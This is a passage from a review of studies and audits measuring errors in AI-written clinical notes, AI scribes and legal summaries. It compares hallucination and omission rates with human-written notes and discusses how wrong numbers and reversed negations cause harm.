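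The method may partly explain why almost no omissions were found. Nakano and Imura describe comparing each statement in the AI output with the record, which is much better at finding statements that shouldn't be there than at finding missing ones. All these errors were in drafts that therapists corrected before use. Even with the corrections, the median time to produce a summary fell from 23 minutes to 10.

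### Two early comparisons with doctors

Two papers published in journals in 2024 influenced the debate over whether AI summaries could match doctors', but both tested models that are now several generations old. The more optimistic was *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023 preprint). Ten physicians compared GPT-4's summaries of radiology reports, patient questions and progress notes with summaries by medical experts. The physicians preferred GPT-4's in 36% of cases and the experts' in 19%, and judged the rest equivalent.

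For the harm analysis, physicians considered 71 pairs of summaries in which reviewers had noticed a difference in completeness or correctness, and judged what might happen if a hospital used the worse one. Expert summaries scored 14% for the likelihood of harm and 22% for its extent, against 12% and 16% for GPT-4's. The differences are small. The team assumed that pairs without a noticeable difference did no harm, so if GPT-4 and the expert both left out the same diagnosis, the omission wouldn't have counted against either. The summaries were also very short, averaging under 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the result is weak evidence about summaries of a whole hospital stay.

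The other paper, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), found the doctors' notes safer. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 to write the notes that emergency doctors pass to the ward when they admit a patient. Three emergency physicians rated the safety of the AI note and the doctor's note for each of 50 patients, from 1 (life-threatening) to 5 (no risk). The AI notes averaged 4.06 and the doctors' notes 4.50. No note got a 1, but 11 of the 150 overall safety ratings for AI notes were 2s, compared with one for the doctors' notes.

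Hallucinations were a minor problem there, and the raters worried more about missing information and faulty logic. The automatic scores strongly favoured the AI notes, which scored 0.322 on a version of ROUGE that counts shared word pairs, compared with 0.088 for the doctors' notes. Much of that gap is probably because the reference texts came from the same curated set that the team used to train the model.

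### AI scribes in clinics

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note. Hospitals have adopted scribes faster than researchers have audited them, and the audits from real clinics mostly rely on the doctors who use the scribes.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed check in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They rated the severity of each kind of error from 0 to 5, based on the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

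Omissions affected 18% of the drafts, hallucinations 11.5%, and what the team called accidental inclusions 9.3%. In an accidental inclusion, the scribe misused or misattributed something from the conversation. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5, for serious or imminent risk. One included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the doctor had not recommended. Another wrongly listed diabetes as one of the patient's conditions, and a third left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. If the 356 drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 would have contained an error that serious.

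As in the Tortus audit, hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be serious. Nine of 41 hallucinations scored 4 or 5, compared with seven of 64 omissions. Unlike in that audit, serious omissions did not outnumber serious hallucinations.

The physicians were volunteers and early adopters, and most rated fewer notes than the team asked for. They filled in the survey a median of about four hours after the visit, working from memory instead of a transcript. A doctor who has forgotten that a patient mentioned weight loss won't notice it's missing from the note, so the count of omissions may well be too low.

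Other reports from live use are less precise. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, including invented drug allergies and blood pressure readings. This share of staff can't be compared with a share of notes, because one person could report a single hallucination after hundreds of consultations.

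In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, doctors checked a random selection of their own notes and found hallucinations and omissions "infrequent". A reviewer doesn't need the algorithm to compare a note with a recording of the visit, although the authors argue that independent checking is difficult because the companies keep their algorithms secret.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for three commercial scribes in *One note in three*. They ran the same 142 consultations through each product, mostly in August 2026, which produced 565 notes. The consultations were recordings and transcripts from research collections and scenarios the team wrote, so there were no real patients. AI models proposed possible errors, then two more AI reviewers tried to refute each one, with a third to break ties. The 618 findings that survived affected 31.3% of the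 notes. The team estimates that these findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

Many of the errors involved allergies, medication or an invented patient identity. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In one call, the doctor said an examination wasn't possible, but the note described one, including the appearance of the rash. A scribe connected to the patient's record would already have the correct name and date. Excluding errors in those two details, the share of affected notes falls to 24.8%.

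Two clinicians checked samples of the findings. One, an author of the paper, agreed with 20 of 21, and the other, who had no part in the study, agreed with all 12. The author also looked at nine candidates that the AI reviewers had rejected and thought all nine were genuine failures. So by that clinician's standard, the one-in-three figure excludes some real errors.

Ontario's purchasing agency tested each AI scribe on only two simulated conversations before approving 20 vendors. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), 12 of the 20 scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one conversation, and nine fabricated information. Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*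 (2026) reported that all 20 had some problem with accuracy.

Two conversations are far too few to estimate any vendor's error rate, though 12 wrong drugs would be hard to attribute to chance. The age of the tests is a better objection. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reported that Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, criticized the evaluation as several years old and said that newer scribes are better. The 2026 results from Fox and colleagues suggest that drug errors still occur, but don't show whether they have become rarer.

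Record summaries from newer models have had less scrutiny of this kind. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on data from their company's cancer-monitoring app. Clinical staff at Guy's and St Thomas' in London gave the summaries no low ratings for accuracy, completeness or any other listed quality. But one reviewer gave an overall quality score of 2 out of 5, with written comments about medication doses. The model did not have the medication information that the reviewer expected. The team didn't count errors or grade their harm, so the results can't be compared with those of the other studies.

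### Errors in human-written notes

AI error rates mean little without doctors' error rates for comparison, because doctors also forget things and occasionally record things that never happened. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcripts given to GPT-4. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions. The discharge comparison found the same pattern, though its difference in hallucinations could have been due to chance. In Van Veen and colleagues' study, 12% of the experts' summaries contained invented information, compared with 5% of GPT-4's. One physician reader blamed the AI for a urinary tract infection that a human expert had invented.

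Fox and colleagues cite two other comparisons that favour human note-takers. Palm and colleagues (2025), who worked for a scribe vendor, found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared eleven AI scribes with eighteen human note-takers on five standard cases, and blinded raters scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality.

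Asgari and colleagues say that their best prompts made fewer errors than humans do, but their human rate of one error and four omissions per note comes from an older study by other researchers. Different reviewers counted those errors and didn't separate major from minor ones. All 450 notes in the Tortus audit averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions each. If the two groups of reviewers were equally strict, the AI notes had fewer hallucinations than the human notes and about as many omissions.

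The most consistent result is that AI leaves out more than doctors do when it summarizes a hospital stay or an emergency visit. GPT-4's summaries were more complete than the experts' only on Van Veen and colleagues' short texts. All of these studies compared unedited AI drafts with doctors' finished work. They don't measure the error rate after doctors have corrected the drafts, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to buy an AI scribe.

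### Why the totals differ so much

The audits differ widely when their serious errors are converted to a rate per 100 documents. "False statements" here means hallucinations, inaccuracies and accidental inclusions.

| Audit | What counts as serious | False statements per 100 | Omissions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Major | 19 | 64 |
| Nakano and Imura | Major | 91 | 9 |
| Taylor and colleagues | 4–5 out of 5 | 4 | 2 |
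| Williams and colleagues, emergency visits, GPT-4 | 4 or more out of 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Williams and colleagues, discharge, GPT-4 Turbo | 4 or more out of 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Williams and colleagues, discharge, physicians | 4 or more out of 7 | 0 | 5 |

Much of the gap between the first two rows and the rest comes from the definitions, since "major" covers far milder errors than a 4 on the 0–7 scale.

The number of errors found also depends on the standard for confirming them. Fox and colleagues had the same AI model review 1,295 possible errors twice, changing only the instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% of them when told to reject any error it could defensibly refute, and 79.0% under lenient instructions. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes were judged to contain an error. Doctors might vary less than these AI reviewers, but they also have their own thresholds,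 and none of the four human audits that Fox and colleagues compared directly with their own measured the effect of those thresholds.

This makes it hard to say which kind of error is most common. Omissions made up 90% of all errors in the Tortus audit and 60% of GPT-4 Turbo's in the discharge study, but only 23% of the findings in Fox and colleagues' audit. Yet when Fox and colleagues counted notes instead of errors, 15.4% had an omission, close to the 18% that Taylor and colleagues found in live use.

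The type of document can also affect whether omissions or incorrect entries are more common. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe with a camera on simulated medication histories. Of 2,160 items, 46 were wrong: 36 were incorrect entries, such as the wrong drug in a combination pill, and 10 were omissions. A medication history has a slot for each drug's name, strength and dose, so the scribe has fewer decisions to make about what to leave out, and the camera can read the labels.

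Despite these differences, most errors in the audits that graded harm on a finer scale were mild, but a small number could have injured someone. Other studies provide some support for both patterns from the Tortus audit. Hallucinations were also more likely to be serious in Taylor and colleagues' clinics, and omissions made up most of the worst errors in the discharge study. But the emergency-department and Kyoto results are reasons not to treat either pattern as a general rule.

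### Judged harm and recorded harm

None of these audits traced an error to an injured patient. Even in live use, Taylor and colleagues' physicians rated only potential harm.

Reports from outside the research literature show that errors get past the draft stage. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, the official patients' champion, found scribes had mistranscribed drugs and diagnoses. According to the article, 27 scribes are in use and none is regulated as a medical device. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription and then found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter. Such an error could clearly cause harm, since a history of drug use can affect how doctors treat someone, but no injury was recorded in this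 case.

Lawyers and insurers may end up with better records of harm from AI notes than researchers do. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, reports warnings that hard-to-detect mistakes in notes could lead to medical errors and lawsuits. Few cases have been confirmed so far, but that is weak evidence of safety, because an AI error in a signed note looks the same as the doctor's own. Someone investigating a wrong dose a month later may have no reason to ask whether the doctor or the AI wrote it.

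## What have lawyers found when checking AI summaries?

Lawyers have audited AI summaries less often than clinicians have, and on a smaller scale. Their main tests cover summaries of court judgments and business documents. AI errors have also come before judges in more than 2,000 recorded cases, but most of those cases involve invented citations.

### Missing reasoning in digests of judgments

A team from Seoul National University and the telecoms company KT released *TriBench-Ko* in May 2026. One annotator drafted yes-or-no questions from Korean judgments and planted a specific kind of error in some of the statements. Three attorneys then checked every question independently, discussed disagreements with the annotator, and discarded any question they couldn't agree on. The team put the remaining 1,414 questions to 13 models.

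OpenAI's gpt-5.4 had the best overall score. Across the test's four kinds of court work, its F1 was 0.933 for hallucinations but only 0.533 for omissions. F1 penalises both false alarms and misses. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would get about 0.5 here. Gpt-5.4 answered about 104 of the 180 omission questions correctly, while guessing would average 90. A model from KT answered the most correctly, about 112, but a difference of eight questions could easily be due to chance.

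On summaries alone, the 13 models averaged 86.3% accuracy on questions about hallucinations and 60.0% on questions about omissions. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 58.2% on either type. There were only 55 omission questions about summaries, so the average model got one more right than this strategy would have (33 versus 32).

The borrower in the mortgage judgment had a low IQ from childhood and no regular schooling, and had always depended on family. The summary that A.X 3.1 Light accepted reversed the outcome and reduced capacity to something like a fixed IQ threshold. A lawyer who trusted that threshold might turn away a client whose IQ was a few points above it. But A.X 3.1 Light answered "yes" to every question in the test, so its acceptance of this summary is evidence of very little.

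Qwen3.5-9B's mistake is more informative, because it answered "yes" only about half the time. The summary it accepted left out, among other reasoning, the Court's explanation of why appearing in person and signing did not prove that the borrower understood the contract. A lawyer whose client had signed a similar contract would need that argument but wouldn't learn from the summary that it existed.

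GPT-4o accepted a third flawed summary of the same case, which argued for treating the contract as voidable rather than void. A void contract never had any effect, whereas a voidable one stands until someone cancels it, often within a time limit. A client who relied on the wrong word could wait too long to cancel.

The 13 models only accepted or rejected summaries, so the result is more relevant to a court that wants AI to check digests than to one that wants AI to write them. The low score for gpt-5.4 doesn't mean that it leaves vital reasoning out of half the digests it writes. To check a digest, a model has to notice that something is absent and decide whether it matters, whereas it has the judgment's reasoning in front of it when writing one.

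The wording of the questions may also have lowered the omission scores. The paper's sample questions about summaries ask whether the summary is accurate. If the omission questions used the same wording, a model could reasonably answer "yes" for an incomplete summary that contained nothing false.

### False statements about US Supreme Court cases

Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues (2025) tested model-written summaries in *CaseSumm*. They paid second- and third-year law students to read US Supreme Court opinions and five summaries of each, without telling them who wrote which. GPT-4 Turbo wrote one summary, and Mistral 7B, a small open model that the team had trained on official summaries of other cases, wrote another. The other three were the official summary, called a syllabus, and summaries from the legal publisher Westlaw and the free website Oyez.

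The students completed 57 readings of 33 cases. They ranked the summaries on completeness, relevance, clarity and style, and counted the false statements in each. They most often preferred GPT-4 Turbo's summaries, especially for clarity, and found them about as accurate as the syllabuses. Roughly a fifth of the Mistral summaries contained at least one false statement.

The team then compared the summaries that students had flagged with the opinions, and published six of the errors.

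| Model | In the summary | In the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | An applicant to law school was Black | The applicant was almost certainly white |
| Mistral | "Sherbert v. Velelline" | "Sherbert v. Verner" |
| Mistral | Police held a suspect incommunicado for five or seven days after he signed a statement | The suspect testified that this lasted until five or seven days after his arrest |
| Mistral | A trial court ruled the Texas death penalty scheme unconstitutional | The trial court rejected all the prisoner's arguments and lifted the stay of execution |
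| GPT-4 Turbo | The Supreme Court rejected a state's interest in preserving the flag as a symbol | The Court assumed that the interest was valid but still ruled against the state |
| GPT-4 Turbo | An accounting regulator oversees the audits of public companies | The regulator's powers over accounting firms are much wider |

The students counted each of these as one error. The misspelt case name would waste a few minutes. The death penalty error presents a prisoner's loss as a win, and a defence lawyer could build an argument on it.

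The error about the suspect matters because *Haynes v. Washington* was about whether police had pressured him into confessing, and isolation that began after he signed couldn't have influenced his decision to sign. A reviewer who didn't know what the case was about would probably call the error a small mistake about dates.

Heddaya and colleagues describe Mistral's errors as more egregious and GPT-4 Turbo's as subtler, but the more egregious errors aren't necessarily more dangerous. Anyone who searches for "Sherbert v. Velelline" will find that no such case exists, so the probability of missing the error (*u*) is low. The flag error is far more plausible, and a lawyer could cite the Court as having rejected an interest that it had only assumed, for the sake of argument, to be valid.

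Automatic scores ranked the models in the opposite order from the students. The trained Mistral model beat GPT-4 Turbo by 23.0 to 19.2 on ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, and by 65.1 to 64.6 on BERTScore. The reference texts were official syllabuses, and Mistral had learned the structure and phrasing of such syllabuses by training on 5,455 of them. The handoff notes tested by Hartman and colleagues probably benefited in the same way.

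Length also helped Mistral. Its summaries averaged 447 words and GPT-4 Turbo's averaged 321, so Mistral's were more likely to include words from the reference syllabuses, which averaged 750.

ROUGE scores correlated moderately with the students' rankings for completeness (0.54 to 0.57), but had almost no correlation with their rankings for clarity and a negative correlation with their rankings for relevance. The paper doesn't report how ROUGE correlated with the number of false facts, which would matter most to a lawyer.

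The students were not yet lawyers, they checked only 33 cases, and the models date from 2023. The differences between the kinds of error are therefore more useful today than the error rates.

### How lawyers' own summaries compare

The students ranked the official syllabuses surprisingly low, even though a court attorney writes them and the Justices approve them. The only AI summaries they beat were Mistral's, and only on factual accuracy. Westlaw's summaries, which averaged just 142 words, ranked below average for completeness, clarity and style, though law firms pay for them.

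The first Vals Legal AI Report, which the testing company Vals AI published in February 2025, found a larger gap. Large law firms supplied 20 documents and listed the facts they expected a good summary of each to include, 197 in total. An AI judge then checked the summaries for each fact and marked it pass or fail.

| Who wrote the summaries | Expected facts included |
|---|---|
| CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters) | 77.2% |
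| Harvey Assistant | 72.1% |
| Oliver (Vecflow) | 62.4% |
| Vincent AI (vLex) | 58.9% |
| Lawyers | 50.3% |

The lawyers left out about 98 of the 197 facts, while CoCounsel left out about 45. That difference is too large to be explained by chance. The lawyers also did worse than Vincent AI, but with so few documents, chance could explain that difference.

These scores mostly measure omissions. Each check looked for one expected fact, so a tool could apparently invent an indemnity clause and lose no points if it included the expected facts. Longer answers also tended to score higher, and the lawyers wrote the shortest ones. Vals AI suggests the lawyers may have been brief because nobody told them the summary's audience or purpose, as a client normally would.

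One document was a US rule requiring investment advisers to report suspicious transactions of 5,000 dollars or more. Every AI tool except Harvey left out that threshold. One sample answer omitted it but mentioned a 10,000-dollar threshold that applied to a different report. An adviser reading that answer could easily use the wrong figure and fail to report a suspicious payment of 7,000 dollars. The omission counted as one failed check out of 197, the same as any other missing detail.

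Lawyers also omit caveats. In a separate part of the study, Vals asked whether a party could end a particular contract because of a breach. The lawyers correctly answered yes but didn't mention that the other side sometimes had a period to fix the breach. All four AI tools included this caveat. A client who acted on the lawyers' answer might end the contract too early and so breach it themselves.

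The study's nearest equivalent to a deposition summary was a set of 30 questions about six long transcripts. Harvey passed 77.8% of the checks, Vincent AI 64.8% and the lawyers 53.7%. One question asked how many lawyers represented Elizabeth Holmes, the former head of the blood-testing company Theranos, when she testified in 2017. Only Vincent AI found all five: the three listed for her on page 2 of the transcript and two of the company's lawyers, who say on page 14 that they represent her as well.

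Farzi and colleagues treat hallucinations as inherent in AI summaries and built a tool that helps lawyers find omissions and unsupported claims in deposition summaries.

Companies could withdraw before Vals published its results, and LexisNexis withdrew its product from the summary test. At least one of the remaining companies was a Vals customer. The products have changed since then, so the scores are little help to a firm choosing one now.

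In an older trial, from early 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, a financial regulator, compared its staff with Llama2-70B, a Meta model from 2023. Both summarized submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, and assessors gave the staff summaries 81% and the AI summaries 47%. The model is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The staff may also have had an advantage because, unlike the lawyers in the Vals study, they were writing for their own agency and knew what it needed.

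### What court records can and can't show

In April 2025 the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin started a database of court decisions about filings with AI hallucinations. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Quarterly cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by then. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models for the decline, and told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

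The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four counts for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But the database held only about 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). So Charlotin apparently added more than 200 older cases during 2026.

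Most of the errors are fabrications. *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, a small data project by Burton, found invented cases or citations in 91% of 342 US cases up to October 2025. One case can contain several kinds of error. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that first drew wide attention to the problem.

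These numbers can't show that fabrication is the most common AI error in legal work, let alone the most harmful. An error enters the database only if someone puts it in a court filing, the opponent or judge notices it, the court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. An invented citation is likely to be noticed, since a clerk can search for the case and find nothing. A skewed summary of a real judgment is harder to catch because the citation is correct, so someone has to read the judgment to find the problem.

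The effect on the totals could be large. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 briefs that cite an invented case and 1,000 that distort a real one. If courts catch half of the inventions and 2% of the distortions, the database will contain 500 inventions and 20 distortions, even though both were equally common. The 980 distortions that nobody noticed are also the errors most likely to have influenced a ruling.

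Many legal summaries never reach a court. If a manager signs a contract because the summary left out a penalty clause, the company may pay the penalty without anyone reporting an AI error.

National collections have similar gaps. National Magazine's *The Missing Defendant in Canada's Fictitious Case Law Crisis* reports at least 249 fictitious citations in 138 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and April 2026. That count deliberately excludes distorted summaries. Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* provisionally attributes 64 of 100 entries to people or companies without a lawyer and 18 to lawyers or law firms. Lee warns that these figures don't establish who makes more errors, and that some entries may not involve AI.

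Sanctions are also a poor measure of harm, because judges punish lawyers mainly for failing to check their work, and that failure may not have harmed the client. Langham (2026) counted 524 US cases in the database for 2025, with 97 monetary sanctions and 59 disciplinary referrals.

An AFP report, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), describes a lawyer whose clerk had found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the rulings. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered three hours of training, but still granted part of the client's motion.

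False accounts of evidence are sometimes discovered. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction. This resembles a summary error much more than a fake citation does, because the false statement was about what a witness had said. Appeal judges can check such a claim against the trial record, but a lawyer using a deposition summary to decide whether to settle may never check it against the transcript.

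### Legal tests rarely grade severity

Neither *TriBench-Ko* nor *CaseSumm* graded errors by severity. *TriBench-Ko* came closer because its omission questions covered only content that the legal standard required, which is similar to a test of materiality. But it treated a missing precedent and a missing finding of incapacity alike.

Other legal studies have recorded different things. For *Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law* (2025), legal scholars and students checked AI summaries of 50 Indian judgments field by field, marking each field as a true or false positive or negative. For *BriefMe* (2025), an author with legal expertise read 105 AI summaries of sections from legal briefs to check whether an AI judge's quality scores made sense. In *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test based on Chinese law, AI judges record which detailed types of error occur, such as applying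 a lower-ranking law in place of a higher one.

Knowing the type of an error can help a lawyer guess how severe it is, but it can't replace grading the severity itself. Citing the wrong paragraph of the right statute might be harmless in one case but double the prison sentence a client expects in another.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a follow-up on legal research, did use weights. Lawyers and law librarians scored answers to 200 questions without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50%, the quality of the sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%. These weights apply to qualities of the answer, not to the consequences of its errors. An answer that gave the wrong deadline for an appeal but cited good sources and was easy to read could score 50 out of 100, 10 points less than a correct and equally readable answer with no sources.

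## How harmful are wrong numbers, reversed negations and misattributions?

A wrong number, a reversed negation or a misattribution may change only a digit, a "not" or a name. The harm depends mainly on whether the error would lead the reader to a different decision. Researchers have measured all three kinds of error in medicine, though often in tasks other than summarization. In law, the evidence is mostly individual examples.

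### How numbers go wrong

Speech recognition can turn "fifteen" into "fifty". A model can pick last year's blood result instead of last week's, drop a unit, or merge two measurements. It can also extract the right number but misinterpret it. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), a study of medical calculations, treats this as a separate type of error.

*Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (Shukla, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a dangerous case from the home monitoring of people with dementia. One patient had a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two figures in a reading) of 177 mmHg, above the study's upper limit of 140. The model's summary for that day read "Blood pressure remained within normal limits." This sentence is false even though it contains no numbers. A doctor who read it would have little reason to look up the measurements,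 and could miss a patient who needed a repeat reading or different medication.

In another patient's summary, the model did report high blood pressure, but gave the peak as 150 and the time as 13:00 to 13:30. The real peak was 188, and the high readings came between 14:36 and 17:55. Both peaks are above 140, so the label "abnormally high" was correct. But doctors commonly use 180 as the threshold for severe high blood pressure, and three of this patient's readings were above it. A doctor might treat a peak of 188 the same day but wait until the next appointment to deal with a peak of 150.

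### Decision thresholds

These cases suggest a general way to judge a wrong number. Let *x* be the true value and *x̂* the value in the summary. The reader takes action *a*(*x̂*) after seeing the summary, but would have taken *a*(*x*) after seeing the source. If *L* is the loss from taking an action when the true value is *x*, the harm from relying on the error is

$$L(a(\hat{x}),\, x) - L(a(x),\, x)$$

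This difference corresponds to *h* × *s* in the expected-harm formula. It is zero whenever both values lead to the same action, however far apart they are. With a dose, the patient receives the stated amount, so the important thresholds are the limits of the safe and effective range.

The examples in this table are invented.

| Source | Summary | Size of error | Does it change what happens? |
|---|---|---|---|
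| Digoxin (a heart drug), 0.125 mg a day | 0.13 mg | 4% | No, the pharmacist dispenses the standard tablet |
| Digoxin, 0.125 mg a day | 1.25 mg | Tenfold | Yes, the dose is toxic |
| Vitamin B12, 100 micrograms a day | 1,000 micrograms | Tenfold | Hardly, doctors prescribe both doses |
| HbA1c (average blood sugar), 6.4% | 6.6% | 0.2 points | Yes, 6.5% is the usual threshold for diabetes |
| HbA1c, 10.4% | 10.9% | 0.5 points | Rarely, both are far too high |
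| Last day to sue, 14 March | 15 March | One day | Yes, a claim filed on the 15th is too late |
| Date the other side filed its reply, 14 March | 15 March | One day | Usually not |
| Value of a claim, $74,000 | $76,000 | 3% | Possibly, many US federal cases must involve more than $75,000 |

The two tenfold errors are the same size, and so are the two one-day errors, but only one error in each pair is likely to hurt anyone. The reply date would matter if the reply had been due on the 14th, because the client could then object that the reply was late. A reviewer who sees only the two dates can't tell whether there was such a deadline.

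The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. In an example from Fox and colleagues, a doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the AI scribe's note gave 500 mg up to four times a day. A patient who followed the note would get half the intended pain relief. If the scribe had doubled the dose instead, the patient could have taken 8 g a day, twice the usual maximum, and suffered liver damage. Similarly, a lawyer who thinks the deadline to sue is a day earlier than it is will file early and lose nothing.

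Wrong dates in medical notes vary just as much in how harmful they are. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested turned phrases such as "yesterday" into calendar dates. The AI reviewers rated only 2 of 44 such findings as highly important, although a separate grading against a clinical rubric classed 12 of them as critical. The exact date hardly matters for a sore throat, but doctors mostly give clot-dissolving drugs for a suspected stroke within four and a half hours of the first symptoms. A wrong time could deny the patient treatment or lead doctors to give the drug dangerously late.

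A threshold matters only if crossing it would change what the reader does, and harm can also grow with the size of the error. With money, it often grows steadily. A buyer who budgets for a payment of $4 million but owes $4.5 million is short by $500,000. Medical risk also rises gradually, and a sensible doctor treats blood pressures of 139 and 141 much alike. Calling 141 "normal" would be far less serious than calling 177 "normal", although both errors cross the same threshold.

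### How often numbers are wrong

Shukla and colleagues tested summaries of 100 days of monitoring data. Four small open models given the raw readings reported between 0% and 2.1% of the abnormal vital signs. When the prompt included averages, peaks and normal ranges, the best open model reported 36.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given charts, reported 45.7%.

These scores probably exaggerate how much the charts helped. The prompt for the raw readings didn't include the normal ranges, while the prompt for the charts told the model to use set phrases such as "Abnormally High", which the scoring program could easily recognise. A summary that gave the figure 177 without calling it high would have counted as a miss. Even so, the best result left out more than half of the abnormal values. Clarity scores didn't reflect such omissions. An AI judge rated the clarity of Llama 3 8B's summaries of the raw readings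 at 4 out of 5, although they reported no abnormal values, and rated Gemini's summaries at 2.71.

Models do much better when the numbers are already in a written report. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) had the open model gpt-oss:20b copy information from ultrasound reports into a database. The model got 97.3% of the date fields and 92.7% of the numeric fields right, and most of the remaining errors were missing or badly formatted entries, not wrong values. At the numeric fields' error rate, a report with ten numbers has about a 53% chance of at least one failure, if errors are independent. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) tested whether models could find and correct errors in medical notes, and found that the models often handled doses well when the text followed the conventional order of drug, dose and route.

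Fox and colleagues confirmed 37 findings from a search of AI scribes' notes for wrong doses and measurements. In one consultation, a patient recalled an HbA1c of about 7.7%, but the note recorded 7.0%. Doctors often aim for about 7% in people with diabetes, so the wrong figure could suggest that the treatment was working well enough.

Doctors who use AI scribes also complain about medication errors. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments that doctors in a large US hospital system left about individual notes. Medication errors were the largest group, with 72 of 390 safety-related comments (18.5%), but this group included misspelt drug names as well as wrong doses. Only 55 of 470 doctors left written comments, and one left 151. The comments show which errors annoy or worry some doctors, but not how many notes contain them.

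None of the legal audits described so far measured how often summaries get dates or sums wrong. The nearest evidence comes from *LexAgentHallu*, which tests AI agents on questions of Chinese law. Wrong deadlines and wrong routes of appeal occurred together 2.82 times as often as they would if they were independent. Someone who receives both errors could go to the wrong court and discover the mistake only after the real deadline has passed.

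### How negations are reversed

One negation often covers several things, as in "no fever, cough or chest pain", and a summary that moves the cough to another sentence can easily omit the "no". In a consultation, the negation may be a one-word answer to a long question.

Models also have a more basic difficulty with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37–71% of cases, the models gave the same answer as they did without the "not", such as "Madrid". Inside the models, some components suppressed the original answer while promoting another from the same category, such as "Paris". The team reduced the failures by training models to shift further from answers they were more confident about, which suggests that strong associations are hard to override. A summarizer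 is given the negated sentence and mostly needs to preserve it, so we can't use these percentages to predict how often summaries reverse a negation.

"Not" can also mean more than one thing. "No allergies" in a note might mean that the doctor asked and the patient had none, or that nobody has recorded any. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested models on artificial rulebooks in which different meanings of "not" led to different conclusions. When the prompt didn't specify a meaning, two leading models defaulted to the same one, which may not be what whoever wrote a real record meant. Some of the notes that Fox and colleagues checked contained negative answers to questions that nobody had asked. The next doctor to read such a note would think someone had ruled the problem out.

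### When a reversed negation is dangerous

A summary that wrongly denies a symptom is usually more dangerous than one that wrongly reports it, because doctors tend to investigate reported symptoms and stop investigating denied ones. If the summary says that a patient with chest pain "denies chest pain", the doctor may not look for a heart attack. If it invents the pain, the patient will probably have an unnecessary ECG. Leaving out an allergy is also usually worse than inventing one, because the omission can lead to a life-threatening reaction, while a false allergy usually means the patient gets a second-choice drug.

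But the second-choice drug may be much worse. In another of Fox and colleagues' examples, a patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies inaudibly, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, and a doctor who trusted the note might not give it. This error is a fabrication, but changing a "no" to a "yes" would have had the same effect.

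In contracts, a reversed negation can change what a party is allowed to do. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, treats "shall not" as a prohibition and "may" as a permission. So if a contract states that the recipient "shall not disclose" confidential information, the claim that the recipient "may disclose" it contradicts the contract. A manager who acted on the wrong version could send a customer list to a competitor, and correcting the error later would not undo the disclosure.

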